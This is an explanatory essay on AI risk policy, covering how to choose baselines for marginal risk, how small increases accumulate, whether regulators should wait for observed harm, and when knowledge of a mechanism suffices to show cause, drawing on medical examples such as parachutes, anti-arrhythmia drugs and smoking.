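A critic could truthfully say that the model doubles the success rate, and the company could truthfully say that it changes nothing, because they are using different comparisons. Comparing the model with web search shows how much difference language models have made, and comparing it with last year's model shows what the upgrade adds. The last two comparisons help determine whether withholding the model would protect anyone, given what people could use instead.

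Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025, it compared the model with closed models and with open ones from Chinese developers. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the company gave more weight than in earlier releases to what the model would add to existing technology, because it could do little about misuse once people had downloaded it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and other open models did about as well. By that comparison, the release added little. However, OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and a model that adds nothing beyond what its rivals offer could still be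 far more helpful than those tools.

The most contentious comparison is with rivals. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to this comparison, explicitly or implicitly. Anthropic and OpenAI said at the time that they might relax their own safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The reasoning is that an attacker would use the rival's model instead, so strict safeguards elsewhere would protect nobody.

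Williams and colleagues reply that this holds only if attackers know about the less protected model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using two models together. Companies also struggle to judge a rival's safeguards because they can't see all of them. The reasoning fails more clearly for accidental harms, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicide, because the harm grows with the number of users. If a chatbot with 10 million users has poor safeguards and one with 100 million users drops to the same standard, the number of people exposed rises from 10 million to 110 million, even though nobody has built a more dangerous model.

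Another objection to the approach is moral. The forum post *Marginal Risk is BS* compares it to the excuse that everyone else is doing it, and argues that it normalizes companies not cooperating to avoid unacceptable risks. Part of the problem is that the excuse is sometimes true. If three companies each offer a model that would be enough for an attack, removing any one model changes nothing, but removing all three might prevent the attack. Each company can then correctly say that its own model made no difference. Finding out whether the models together raised the risk requires comparing a world with all of them to a world with none.

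### How small increases add up

Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a large increase in risk. If every release adds 15 percent to the existing risk, and reviewers block only releases that add more than 20 percent, they would approve every release even though the risk would roughly double after five.

| Release | Risk added to the previous level | Total risk (1 = before the first release) |
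|---|---|---|
| First | 15% | 1.15 |
| Second | 15% | 1.32 |
| Third | 15% | 1.52 |
| Fourth | 15% | 1.75 |
| Fifth | 15% | 2.01 |

All five releases pass, and the risk has doubled. After ten it would have quadrupled.

Trials would probably also miss the individual steps. If 8 percent of people succeed with the old model, a 15 percent improvement brings the rate to 9.2 percent. Researchers would need more than 8,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, compared with about 260 per group to detect a doubling from 8 to 16 percent. A company that always compared its newest model with the previous one could therefore run a long series of honest trials, find no significant difference in any, and still end up with a much more dangerous model than it started with.

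The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* compares this to boiling a frog so gradually that it doesn't notice, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the warning for successive open releases. Raman and colleagues call it a slippery slope and think open-weight models need particular care, because a company can withdraw a closed model but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. An open release therefore permanently raises the baseline for anyone who compares new models with the best one available.

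But the drift comes from allowing a small increase each time, not from making comparisons. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing ones. Regulators who apply that rule can update the baseline as often as they like without the risk gradually rising. An equivalent rule for AI would be very strict, because it would block any model that made even slightly more harm possible.

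### Fixing the baseline and other replies

The most direct remedy is to fix the baseline at a specific date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes baselines without modern AI, such as a world with only the technology of 2023, from baselines that include the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently say which they use, and recommends that they do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise distinguishes risk standards set at a particular time from judgments about what a new model adds. In the example above, a rule that total risk must stay below 1.5 times its starting level would stop the third release.

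A comparison with a fixed date will become harder to run each year, because researchers will have more trouble recruiting people who work as they would have in 2023. It also doesn't show whether a company would prevent any harm by holding back a particular model, since the people who might misuse it can use many others. It is sensible to report a comparison with current conditions as well. The fixed-date comparison shows whether AI as a whole has raised the risk, which a legislature needs to know, and the current comparison shows what a single company can still do about it.

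A claim about added risk is much clearer when it states its baseline. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that open-weight models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world where no such models are openly available and closed models have good safeguards. The number is very uncertain, but the baseline makes its meaning clear. The estimate doesn't cover the release of a second such model when people can already download the first, and the added harm from that release would probably be much smaller.

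Setting a limit on total risk, as the January 2025 report recommends, would also stop the drift, but someone would have to estimate the total. Williams and colleagues note that analysts find this much harder than estimating a difference, because catastrophes are rare and there is little data on them. This difficulty is a large part of why companies turned to marginal risk.

Defenders of the framework by Kapoor and colleagues can add that risk need not accumulate, because defences improve too. If each release raised the risk by 15 percent and better defences then cut it by about 13 percent before the next release, the total would stay level. This possibility is a reason to update the framework's steps on defences with every release, but it doesn't show that defences will keep up. For sexual images made without consent, Kapoor and colleagues thought that good defences would be hard to find.

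Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) combine several of these ideas in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, their guidance for developers of open models. They recommend the closest scrutiny for open models that surpass the best closed ones and lighter measures for those well below them. On its own, this rule would let the threshold rise as the best closed models improve, so they also tell developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. They do not say how large a cumulative increase should prompt a change. They also report that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools, nearly three years after Kapoor and colleagues asked for such comparisons.

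## Whether to wait for observed harm before acting

A careful comparison takes months, and companies and governments often have to decide what to do about a model before the comparison is available. Some people think restrictions should wait for documented harm. Others think less proof should be required when the possible loss is greater, so evidence too weak to justify banning a nuisance could be enough to justify guarding against a catastrophe.

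### The case for waiting

The US government favored waiting for observed harm in a case about a writing assistant called Rytr. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that Rytr let subscribers generate false reviews. The company settled and accepted a ban on offering any AI service that writes reviews. In December 2025 the FTC set the ban aside, partly because it burdened innovation. Christopher Mufarrige, the director of its consumer protection bureau, objected to condemning a technology because someone could misuse it, and said the agency would target fraud and "tangible consumer harm". Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* recounts that two commissioners had opposed the ban from the start. One of them, Melissa Holyoak, wrote that a finding of unfairness requires proof of harm rather than speculation.

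Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in December 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes him as part of a loose coalition that also includes California's governor, Gavin Newsom. Newsom called for rules based on empirical evidence when he vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024.

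Some researchers hold a milder version of this view. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted, but argues that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than those based on demonstrated harm. It adds that the justification must be stronger still if a less restrictive measure, such as making society more resilient, would work. The institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes reducing uncertainty a leading goal of policy.

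One reason to wait is that people can imagine far more disasters than will ever happen. Each detail added to a story about a disaster makes it more vivid but less likely, since every detail has to come true. Requiring observed harm filters out most of these imagined disasters.

Past scares are another reason to wait for observed harm. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on some experiments that moved genes between species, because they feared creating new diseases. Those diseases never appeared, and scientists used the technique to make human insulin for diabetics. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

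Such cases are weaker evidence against acting early than they seem. The biologists resumed their work under containment rules, so nobody knows what would have happened without the rules. A long record of false alarms also doesn't settle how to respond to the next one. If 19 alarms in 20 are false, a precaution that prevents the harm is still worth taking when the real danger would do more than 20 times as much damage as the precaution.

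The most serious reason to wait is that acting early may block something useful. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites research which found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after a potential extension of product liability. Patients who would have benefited from an implant that nobody developed don't know it, and no incident database records their loss. Anyone who demands observed harm before restricting AI should therefore be careful about requiring evidence that a restriction has caused harm before it can be criticised.

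### What people learn by using a system

Gans, an economist, also makes a formal argument for early use. If some harms become apparent only when people use a system, delaying its use postpones both the harms and their discovery.

Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose a system brings $1 billion of benefits a year and, if it turns out to be harmful, does $4 billion of damage a year. Let p be the chance that it is harmful. Over a single year, the expected value of using it is 1 − 4p billion dollars, so it is worth using if p is below 25 percent. Now add a second year, and suppose that a year of full use reveals any harm and that people can then stop. Ignoring any discount for the delay, the expected value over both years is

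(1 − 4p) + (1 − p) = 2 − 5p

which is positive for any p below 40 percent. A system that looks like a bad bet for one year can therefore be worth trying, because people keep it only if it turns out well.

The answer changes if people can't stop using the system once they adopt it. Using it for both years is then worth 2 − 8p. If a laboratory could discover the harm during the first year without anyone using the system, waiting would be worth 1 − p. Immediate use is better only if p is below about 14 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) found in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that adoption should be gradual when society learns about the risks over time. Gans shows that the case for delay depends on whether society can learn about the risks without using the technology.

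In a middle case, only use reveals the harm, and nobody can undo the use. Suppose the chance of discovering the harm in the first year equals the share of people who use the system. If the chance of harm is 20 percent, the best level of use in the first year of this example is about two-thirds of full use, which supports a limited release.

Gans's argument works well for harms that are frequent, visible and easy to stop. If a writing assistant floods shops with fake reviews, people will notice and can switch it off. The argument works badly for open-weight models, which nobody can recall, and worse for rare catastrophes. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 100, there would be about a 90 percent chance of ten years without one. Ten such years would therefore be very weak evidence about whether the chance was 1 in 100 or zero. Casper and colleagues make the same point with the space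 shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect. If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

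The dilemma is worse for some harms than for others. Bengio and colleagues judge that there is now robust evidence about harm from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For other risks, especially those that depend on future capabilities, the evidence comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. A rule of waiting for observed harm would therefore already permit action on sexual images made without consent, but would permit action on engineered pandemics only after one had happened.

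In September 2024, the month of his veto, Newsom asked three senior scholars for advice on how to govern AI. The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), accepts as evidence both observed harm and predictions from historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing. It argues that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that one would cause extensive harm.

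The nuclear example shows that prediction can be enough to justify acting, but it is an unusually easy case because physicists had a well-tested theory of what a bomb would do. There is no comparable theory of what a novice could do with a chatbot. Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature, and recommend that policymakers focus on marginal risk.

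They also warn that early choices are hard to undo. Researchers had pointed out security weaknesses in networked computers by the 1970s. In 1988 the Morris worm, a student's self-copying program, infected 5 to 10 percent of all machines on the internet within a day. Governments mostly responded to individual incidents, and the weaknesses persisted as the internet became commercial. The downsides of acting earlier are harder to estimate. A more secure internet might also have grown more slowly, to the detriment of people who benefited from its openness.

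### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues worry that industries use demands for evidence to delay rules they dislike. The main precedents they cite are tobacco and fossil fuels, and Bommasani and colleagues describe both cases in more detail.

By the 1950s several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the American Cancer Society had found that smokers' death rate was 52 percent higher than nonsmokers'. Tobacco companies confirmed the danger in their own research, but in public they stressed uncertainty and funded organisations that called for more studies. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packs.

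Oil companies also knew more than they admitted. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, described a 25 percent rise in carbon dioxide by 2000 as realistic and linked it to melting ice caps and rising seas. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the risk, six months after an engineer warned its task force that climate change could halt world economic growth.

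Fossil fuels are a closer precedent than tobacco for acting on predictions of harm from AI, because scientists predicted the damage from fossil fuels before they could detect it. With tobacco, researchers had already counted deaths among smokers, so even someone who insisted on observed harm could have supported strict rules by the early 1960s. The tobacco case shows the danger of continuing to raise the standard after the evidence arrives.

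Neither precedent shows that people who ask for more evidence about AI are acting in bad faith. Casper and colleagues print a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress about AI, and ask readers to guess which is which. The two are worded similarly, but honest scientists also ask for more evidence in much the same words. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not attributing the tobacco and oil companies' motives to AI companies.

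*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) provides some evidence on whether AI companies flood regulators with technical material. It analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence than the others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. However, it counted citations, so it would miss a company that spread doubt without citing anything, or that paid for the research other people cited.

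### One decision, worked through

The idea that the required proof should fall as the stakes rise comes from a simple calculation. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and would halve the chance of a one-trillion-dollar loss, such as a severe pandemic. If p is the yearly chance of that loss without the safeguard, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of

½ × p × $1,000,000,000,000

each year. This exceeds $20 million when p is greater than 0.00004, or 1 in 25,000. In general, a safeguard pays when

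p > C / (r × L)

where C is its yearly cost, r is the fraction by which it reduces the chance of the loss, and L is the size of the loss. If the possible loss were a billion dollars instead of a trillion, the same safeguard would pay only above 1 in 25.

Nobody can measure a chance of 1 in 25,000 directly. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a related objection in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, arguing that estimating the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI isn't meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. But a government that rejects the safeguard because of its cost is acting as though the chance were below 1 in 25,000, even if it refuses to give a number. To use the calculation, it only has to judge whether the chance is above or below that figure. The calculation can't settle the matter when informed people's estimates range from 1 in a million to 1 in a thousand.

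The 1 in 25,000 figure is also correct only if the safeguard costs nothing beyond the $20 million, which is rarely true. A safeguard that makes a model refuse questions about viruses will block some from vaccine researchers. Suppose this prevents legitimate work worth $480 million a year, and nine in ten of the attackers the safeguard would have stopped use another company's model instead, so the safeguard reduces the chance of the loss by 5 percent rather than 50.

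| Assumptions | Yearly chance above which the safeguard pays |
|---|---|
| The original example | 1 in 25,000 |
| Most attackers switch to another model | 1 in 2,500 |
| The safeguard blocks $480 million of legitimate work | 1 in 1,000 |
| Both | 1 in 100 |

With both changes, the chance has to be 250 times higher for the safeguard to be worthwhile. Whether it is worthwhile can therefore depend more on who the safeguard stops than on how dangerous the model is.

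### When the imagined loss is large enough

People who favour waiting rightly point out that this calculation can make almost any safeguard look worthwhile if the imagined loss is large enough. If the loss were a thousand trillion dollars, the safeguard in the original example would be worth its cost at a yearly chance of 1 in 25 million, and no evidence about AI could distinguish that chance from 1 in 25 billion.

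One check is to count every danger that would pass the same test. Suppose people can imagine a thousand separate trillion-dollar disasters, each with its own safeguard costing $20 million a year. All the safeguards together would cost $20 billion a year. If each disaster had a 1 in 25,000 chance of happening each year, one of them would happen about every 25 years. Someone who finds that rate implausible should conclude that most of the individual estimates are too high.

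Another check is to count the remote catastrophes that the safeguard itself could make more likely, because an analysis that counts only those caused by AI will favour almost any restriction. Suppose the yearly chance of the trillion-dollar pandemic is 1 in 10,000. The $20 million safeguard prevents an expected loss of $50 million a year, for a net gain of $30 million. If it also slows vaccine research enough to raise the yearly chance of an equally bad natural pandemic by 3 in 100,000, that gain disappears.

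Someone who wants a safeguard doesn't have to wait for observed harm, but these checks mean they need to give some reason to think the chance of harm is above the break-even point, such as a threat model with an estimate for each step. The larger the possible loss, the less evidence they need, but they still need some.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive regulation of AI, which limits what developers can do with their systems. But they argue that it is a reason for earlier process regulation, which limits how developers do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation.

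Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for rules that would help produce evidence about AI risks. Developers would, for example, register their most advanced systems with the government, assess the risks, have an independent party assess them too, monitor use after release and report serious incidents. The law would also protect whistleblowers. Without such requirements, companies have a reason not to write down what they know. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw could later help an opposing lawyer.

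Evidence prevents no harm by itself, but it can be very valuable in deciding whether to adopt a safeguard. Suppose officials think there is a 10 percent probability that the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar loss is 1 in 100, and a 90 percent probability that it is negligible. A safeguard that halves the chance of the loss costs $500 million a year, including the value of the work it blocks. It prevents an average of $500 million in losses a year, so adopting it without further evidence gains nothing on average. If officials could learn from a study which situation they were in, they would adopt the safeguard only if the chance was 1 in 100, for an average gain of $450 million a year.

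Critics of the proposal say it would burden developers and lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding items, and that any stricter rules would come because the evidence had persuaded policymakers. The first answer barely covers smaller companies. The second is persuasive if the evidence is good, but none of the proposal's 15 goals specifically requires a comparison with people working without the model, so a developer could file a risk assessment containing only benchmark scores.

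### Asserting and acting

It takes less evidence to justify a safeguard than to show that a model raised the risk of a harm. Much of the disagreement about whether to wait comes from holding both to the same standard. In 2025, for example, several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies did not claim that the models had made an attack more likely.

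In the invented trial described earlier, the probability that the model helped at all was about 82 percent. A researcher shouldn't claim from this result that the model improves people's chances, because such claims would be wrong nearly one time in five. But a company could reasonably pay for a cheap safeguard against a serious harm based on the same result.

Holyoak was right to ask for proof in the Rytr case, because a regulator that finds a company has broken the law is making a claim about that company. That doesn't mean regulators need the same proof before they require AI companies to keep records of misuse. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later turned against the industry's tactics, wrote that political action on social issues should be based on what is "reasonable in the circumstance", and that scientific proof had never been the proper basis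 for it.

People on both sides confuse the evidence needed to justify precautions with the evidence needed to show that harm has occurred. A campaigner with a good case for precaution may claim that the harm is already established, and if that turns out to be false, people will take the next warning less seriously. An executive who correctly says that nobody has shown any harm may conclude that no safeguard is needed, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

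| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The model raised the risk | Evidence that makes an increase very likely, however large or small the stakes |
| The model may have raised the risk | A credible account of how, and no strong evidence against it |
| The safeguard is worth its cost | Reason to think the chance of the loss is above the break-even point |
| The safeguard is not worth its cost | Reason to think the chance is below that point |

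In the original example, the executive would need grounds to believe that the chance of a trillion-dollar loss is below 1 in 25,000 a year. A trial that finds no significant difference between two groups of 100 people is far too little evidence for that.

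## When knowledge of a mechanism is enough to show cause

The argument from capability is an argument from mechanism, because it relies on how a model could lead to harm rather than on a comparison. Doctors have argued for decades about whether this kind of reasoning can show that a treatment works. It was plainly enough for some treatments, but patients died because doctors relied on it for others.

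### Parachutes

The best-known argument against always demanding randomised trials is a satirical paper, *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge* (Smith and Pell, 2003). Smith and Pell searched the medical literature for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. They noted that people have survived falls of more than 10,000 metres without a parachute, and that parachutes sometimes injure their users. They suggested that anyone who insists on randomised trials should volunteer for a trial of parachutes.

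The joke works because everyone knows that parachutes save lives. People know this from physics, but also from what usually happens to someone who falls from a great height without a parachute, which gives them a comparison even though nobody ran a trial. The example supports doing without randomisation, but not without a comparison, when nearly everyone would die without the treatment and nearly everyone lives with it.

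In *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft*, Yeh, Valsdottir and colleagues (2018) approached 92 people on aircraft and enrolled 23, who jumped with either a parachute or an empty backpack. The aircraft were parked and the average jump was from 0.6 metres, so none of the parachutes opened. Nobody in either group died or suffered a major injury. The trial was large enough by its planners' calculation, which assumed that 99 percent of the people without parachutes would die or be badly hurt. Under that assumption, 14 participants would have been enough.

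The parachute trial measured the effect of parachutes on people who were in no danger, because people who would have needed one refused to take part. The trial was also a joke, but real trials can fail in the same way. A study of an AI model can find no effect because the task is too easy, which was a problem with Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot.

### Drugs that should have saved lives

After a heart attack, patients whose hearts produce many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors expected these drugs to save lives. The Japanese *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* points out that doctors prescribed drugs of this type even though nobody had verified that they reduced sudden deaths.

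The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats would prevent deaths. It randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs had been able to suppress, so the first step of the mechanism was known to work in them. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count after an average of ten months: 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5 percent), a risk ratio of 2.4. Deaths from irregular heartbeats, which the drugs should have prevented, numbered 43 with the drugs and 16 with the placebo. The researchers could not explain the excess deaths.

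Extra heartbeats do predict sudden death, and the drugs do suppress them, but the doctors wrongly assumed that the drugs had no other important effects. They treated suppression of the extra beats as a proxy for survival, much as some people treat a model's high score on a virology test as a proxy for help in making a weapon.

*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes an objection to the usual moral of this story. The scholar Holman emphasises the drug companies' financial interests and denies that the case is a sufficient reason to prefer statistical evidence to mechanisms. Holman may be right about why so many doctors trusted the drugs, but it still took a trial to show that they were killing people.

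Similar cases have occurred without any drug company involved. Aronson (2016), in *When I use a word . . . Mechanisms and evidence*, recalls that Dr Benjamin Spock told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts so that the babies wouldn't inhale vomit. Parents followed this advice until studies showed that babies should sleep on their backs. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, says such arguments go wrong in medicine because the body contains many unidentified mechanisms, and even familiar ones can respond unpredictably to treatment. He cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition doctors prescribe them for.

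A trial on one group doesn't by itself show what would happen in another, and judging whether the result carries over usually takes some knowledge of the mechanism. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's result from heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions.

### Smoking and lung cancer

A cause can be established without a randomised trial, as it was for smoking and cancer. But most of the evidence in that case came from comparing smokers with non-smokers, not from understanding how smoke causes cancer.

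Austin Bradford Hill, a British medical statistician, made some of these comparisons with his colleague Richard Doll. In a 1965 lecture, published as *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965), he listed nine things to consider before deciding that an association is causal. The examples below are from that lecture.

| Consideration | Example |
|---|---|
| Strength | Cigarette smokers die of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers |
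| Consistency | The link with smoking appeared in 29 studies that looked back from the disease and 7 that followed people forward |
| Specificity | In a Welsh nickel refinery, only workers in the chemical processes had excess cancers of the lung and nose |
| Temporality | A diet may cause a disease, or the early disease may change the diet |
| Biological gradient | The more cigarettes people smoke a day, the higher their death rate from lung cancer |
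| Plausibility | In the 18th century, nobody could explain why chimney sweeps got cancer of the scrotum |
| Coherence | Lung cancer became more common as smoking did |
| Experiment | If people stop smoking, the disease should become less frequent |
| Analogy | After thalidomide, weaker evidence would be enough against another drug taken in pregnancy |

Teachers often present this list as criteria to tick off, which *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* calls a misreading. Hill said that none of the nine was indispensable and that none could settle whether a link was causal. The fundamental question for him was whether any other explanation was at least as likely as cause and effect. He welcomed a plausible mechanism but thought nobody could demand one, because what seems plausible depends on what biologists know at the time.

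The evidence on smoking was persuasive largely because the difference in death rates was so big. Among the doctors Hill studied, the annual death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per 1,000 for non-smokers, 0.57 for light smokers and 1.39 for those who smoked 15 to 24 cigarettes a day. For those who smoked more, it was 2.27, or 32 times the rate for non-smokers.

Sceptics, including the statistician Ronald Fisher, doubted that smoking caused lung cancer, because some hidden trait might make people both smoke and get the disease. But to produce the ninefold difference in cancer rates by itself, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers and raise the cancer rate at least ninefold. Hill argued that anything so closely tied to smoking should be easy to detect. He was more cautious about heart disease, where smokers' death rate was at most double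 that of non-smokers, because differences in exercise or diet could more easily explain a gap of that size.

### The Russo–Williamson thesis

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally takes two things. One must show that the cause and effect are correlated in the right way, and that there is a mechanism linking them that can account for the correlation. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, restates and defends the thesis. Let A be the suspected cause, B the effect and C the possible confounders, which are factors, such as age, that are linked to both. A and B are correlated in the right way if

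P(B | A, C) ≠ P(B | not A, C)

A still makes a difference to the chance of B among people who are alike in the other respects. The thesis requires only that some mechanism exists, not that anyone knows its details.

Williamson describes two cases from the International Agency for Research on Cancer that show why he wants evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism. The largest study of mobile phones found a correlation between the heaviest use and certain cancers, and a large Swedish study confirmed it. Because there was little evidence of a mechanism, the agency thought chance or bias was the most likely explanation and did not conclude that phones cause cancer. In 2002 the agency also declined to conclude that aristolochic acid, found in some Chinese herbs, causes cancer. It later concluded that the acid does, after the evidence of a mechanism became much stronger, though there were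 few new studies of people.

The thesis conflicts with evidence-based medicine, a movement that ranks clinical trials above reasoning about mechanisms. Howick points out that doctors used aspirin for a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and that they still don't fully understand general anaesthesia. Williamson replies that good enough trials can themselves show that a mechanism exists, by ruling out every other explanation for the difference between the groups. Howick finds this circular, because if that difference is enough to prove that a mechanism exists, it was already enough to prove the cause.

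Howick is right that the reply makes the requirement weaker than it first sounds. The requirement matters most when a trial produces a result that no mechanism could explain. In 2000 a researcher randomly divided the records of 3,393 patients who had been in hospital years earlier and had someone say a prayer for one group. The patients in that group had had significantly shorter fevers and hospital stays. Williamson rejects the result because nothing known to science lets a prayer affect the past. Howick prefers to reject it because of weaknesses in the trial, including tiny differences between the groups and outcomes that the researcher may have picked after seeing the data.

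The two philosophers are closer to agreeing on cases where a trial seems unnecessary. Howick's example is a goitre, a swelling of the thyroid, that is large enough to block the airway. Studies had shown that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe, so it was reasonable to conclude that it would help these patients breathe. Researchers ran a trial anyway, and it confirmed that conclusion.

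Williamson's example is a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of newborn babies whose lungs are failing. Doctors understood well how it worked, and observational studies suggested that it raised survival from about 20 percent to about 80 percent. Researchers still carried out at least five randomised trials, and babies in the comparison groups died. Williamson grants that the trials made the benefit more certain, but thinks the earlier evidence had arguably established it.

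### Four conditions

How large must an effect be before a trial is unnecessary? Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, start with a child who had a plastic bead stuck in one nostril. The mother closed the other nostril and blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came out within ten seconds. If it had been stuck for two hours, that is 720 periods of ten seconds without any movement. Counting half a removal in those two hours, to avoid dividing by zero, the rate of removal rose by a factor of

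1 ÷ (0.5 / 720) = 1,440

One success could be a fluke that someone chose to report, but the technique also worked for 15 of 19 children in a later series. Glasziou and colleagues suggest that ratios above 10 are very likely to reflect a real effect, even if bias has inflated them. They contrast this with hormone replacement therapy, where the ratios were only around 2. The therapy seemed to protect women's hearts in observational studies, but randomised trials later found that it did harm.

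Their work and Howick's suggest four conditions under which knowledge of a mechanism, together with ordinary observation, is enough to show cause:

1. People know what would happen without the cause.
2. The effect is very large compared with that.
3. The chain from cause to effect is short, and someone has checked each link.
4. Nothing else the cause does is likely to cancel the effect.

A short causal chain matters partly because doubts about its links accumulate. An analyst who is 90 percent sure of each link, independently of the others, should be 81 percent sure of a two-link chain but only 53 percent sure of a six-link chain. The parachute meets all four conditions, but the heart drugs did not.

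| | Parachute | Heart drugs | AI makes fake nudes easy | A chatbot makes a pandemic more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome without it | Almost certain death | Uncertain for each patient | Slow, skilled editing | Unknown |
| Size of effect | Huge | Unmeasured before the trial | Very large | Unknown |
| Chain | Short | Gap between extra beats and survival | Short | Long, with unchecked links |
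| Offsetting effects | Rare | Fatal | Minor | Possible |

### Fake nude pictures and pandemics

Suppose a skilled person needs three hours in Photoshop to make a convincing fake nude, and an image model produces one in a minute. The model would be 180 times faster. Even if refusals and failed attempts stretched that minute to 18, it would still be ten times faster. Someone with no editing skills could not have made the picture at all without the model. A tester can check this in an afternoon with a photograph of a consenting adult, and a randomised trial would add almost nothing.

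This shows only that the model makes such pictures much easier to produce than Photoshop does. It doesn't show how much the model adds beyond what other software already allows, or how many more people become victims.

The claim that a chatbot makes a pandemic more likely meets none of the conditions. Nobody knows the yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic without chatbots, or how much a chatbot changes it. An attacker would have to choose a pathogen, obtain it, produce enough of it and release it, and the pathogen would then have to spread. The chatbot might also give the attacker bad advice that wastes months, or help other people develop vaccines. Knowing how a chatbot could help an attacker may justify precautions, but it does not establish that the risk has gone up.

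The comparison with heart drugs is partly misleading, because a drug can poison a patient whereas an attacker can ignore bad advice. A chatbot that troubleshoots experiments better than most virologists therefore seems more likely to help an attacker than to hinder one. But the help could be anything from negligible to decisive, and knowing the probable direction of an effect is not enough to show that it exists.

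Evidence about a mechanism can still settle questions about individual links in the causal chain, such as whether a model correctly explains why an experiment failed. The argument from mechanism would be much stronger for a model that could carry out most of the steps itself, because fewer links would depend on what its user can do.

### Borrowing from epidemiology

Other claims about AI are more like claims about smoking than claims about parachutes. The claim that heavy chatbot use causes depression is one example, because depression is common, has many causes and leaves records that researchers can compare. Some writers have begun to apply the methods of epidemiology to such claims.

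*Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) uses Hill's work as a precedent for acting on statistical patterns without understanding what happens inside a model. It proposes standardised measurements of the risk that a model's outputs conflict with policy or rest on weak evidence. Such measurements could identify unreliable systems, but they would not show whether bad answers injured anyone, whereas Hill counted deaths.

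*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) deals with effects on people, using chatbots and depression as a worked example. It warns that AI can also distort studies of other things, such as a study of social media and depression, which may mislead if it ignores the algorithms that choose what people see. The paper also argues that AI breaks a standard assumption of epidemiology, that an exposure is the same thing for everyone and one person's exposure doesn't affect another's outcome. Unlike a cigarette, which stays much the same from month to month, a chatbot can change overnight if the company that runs it updates it.

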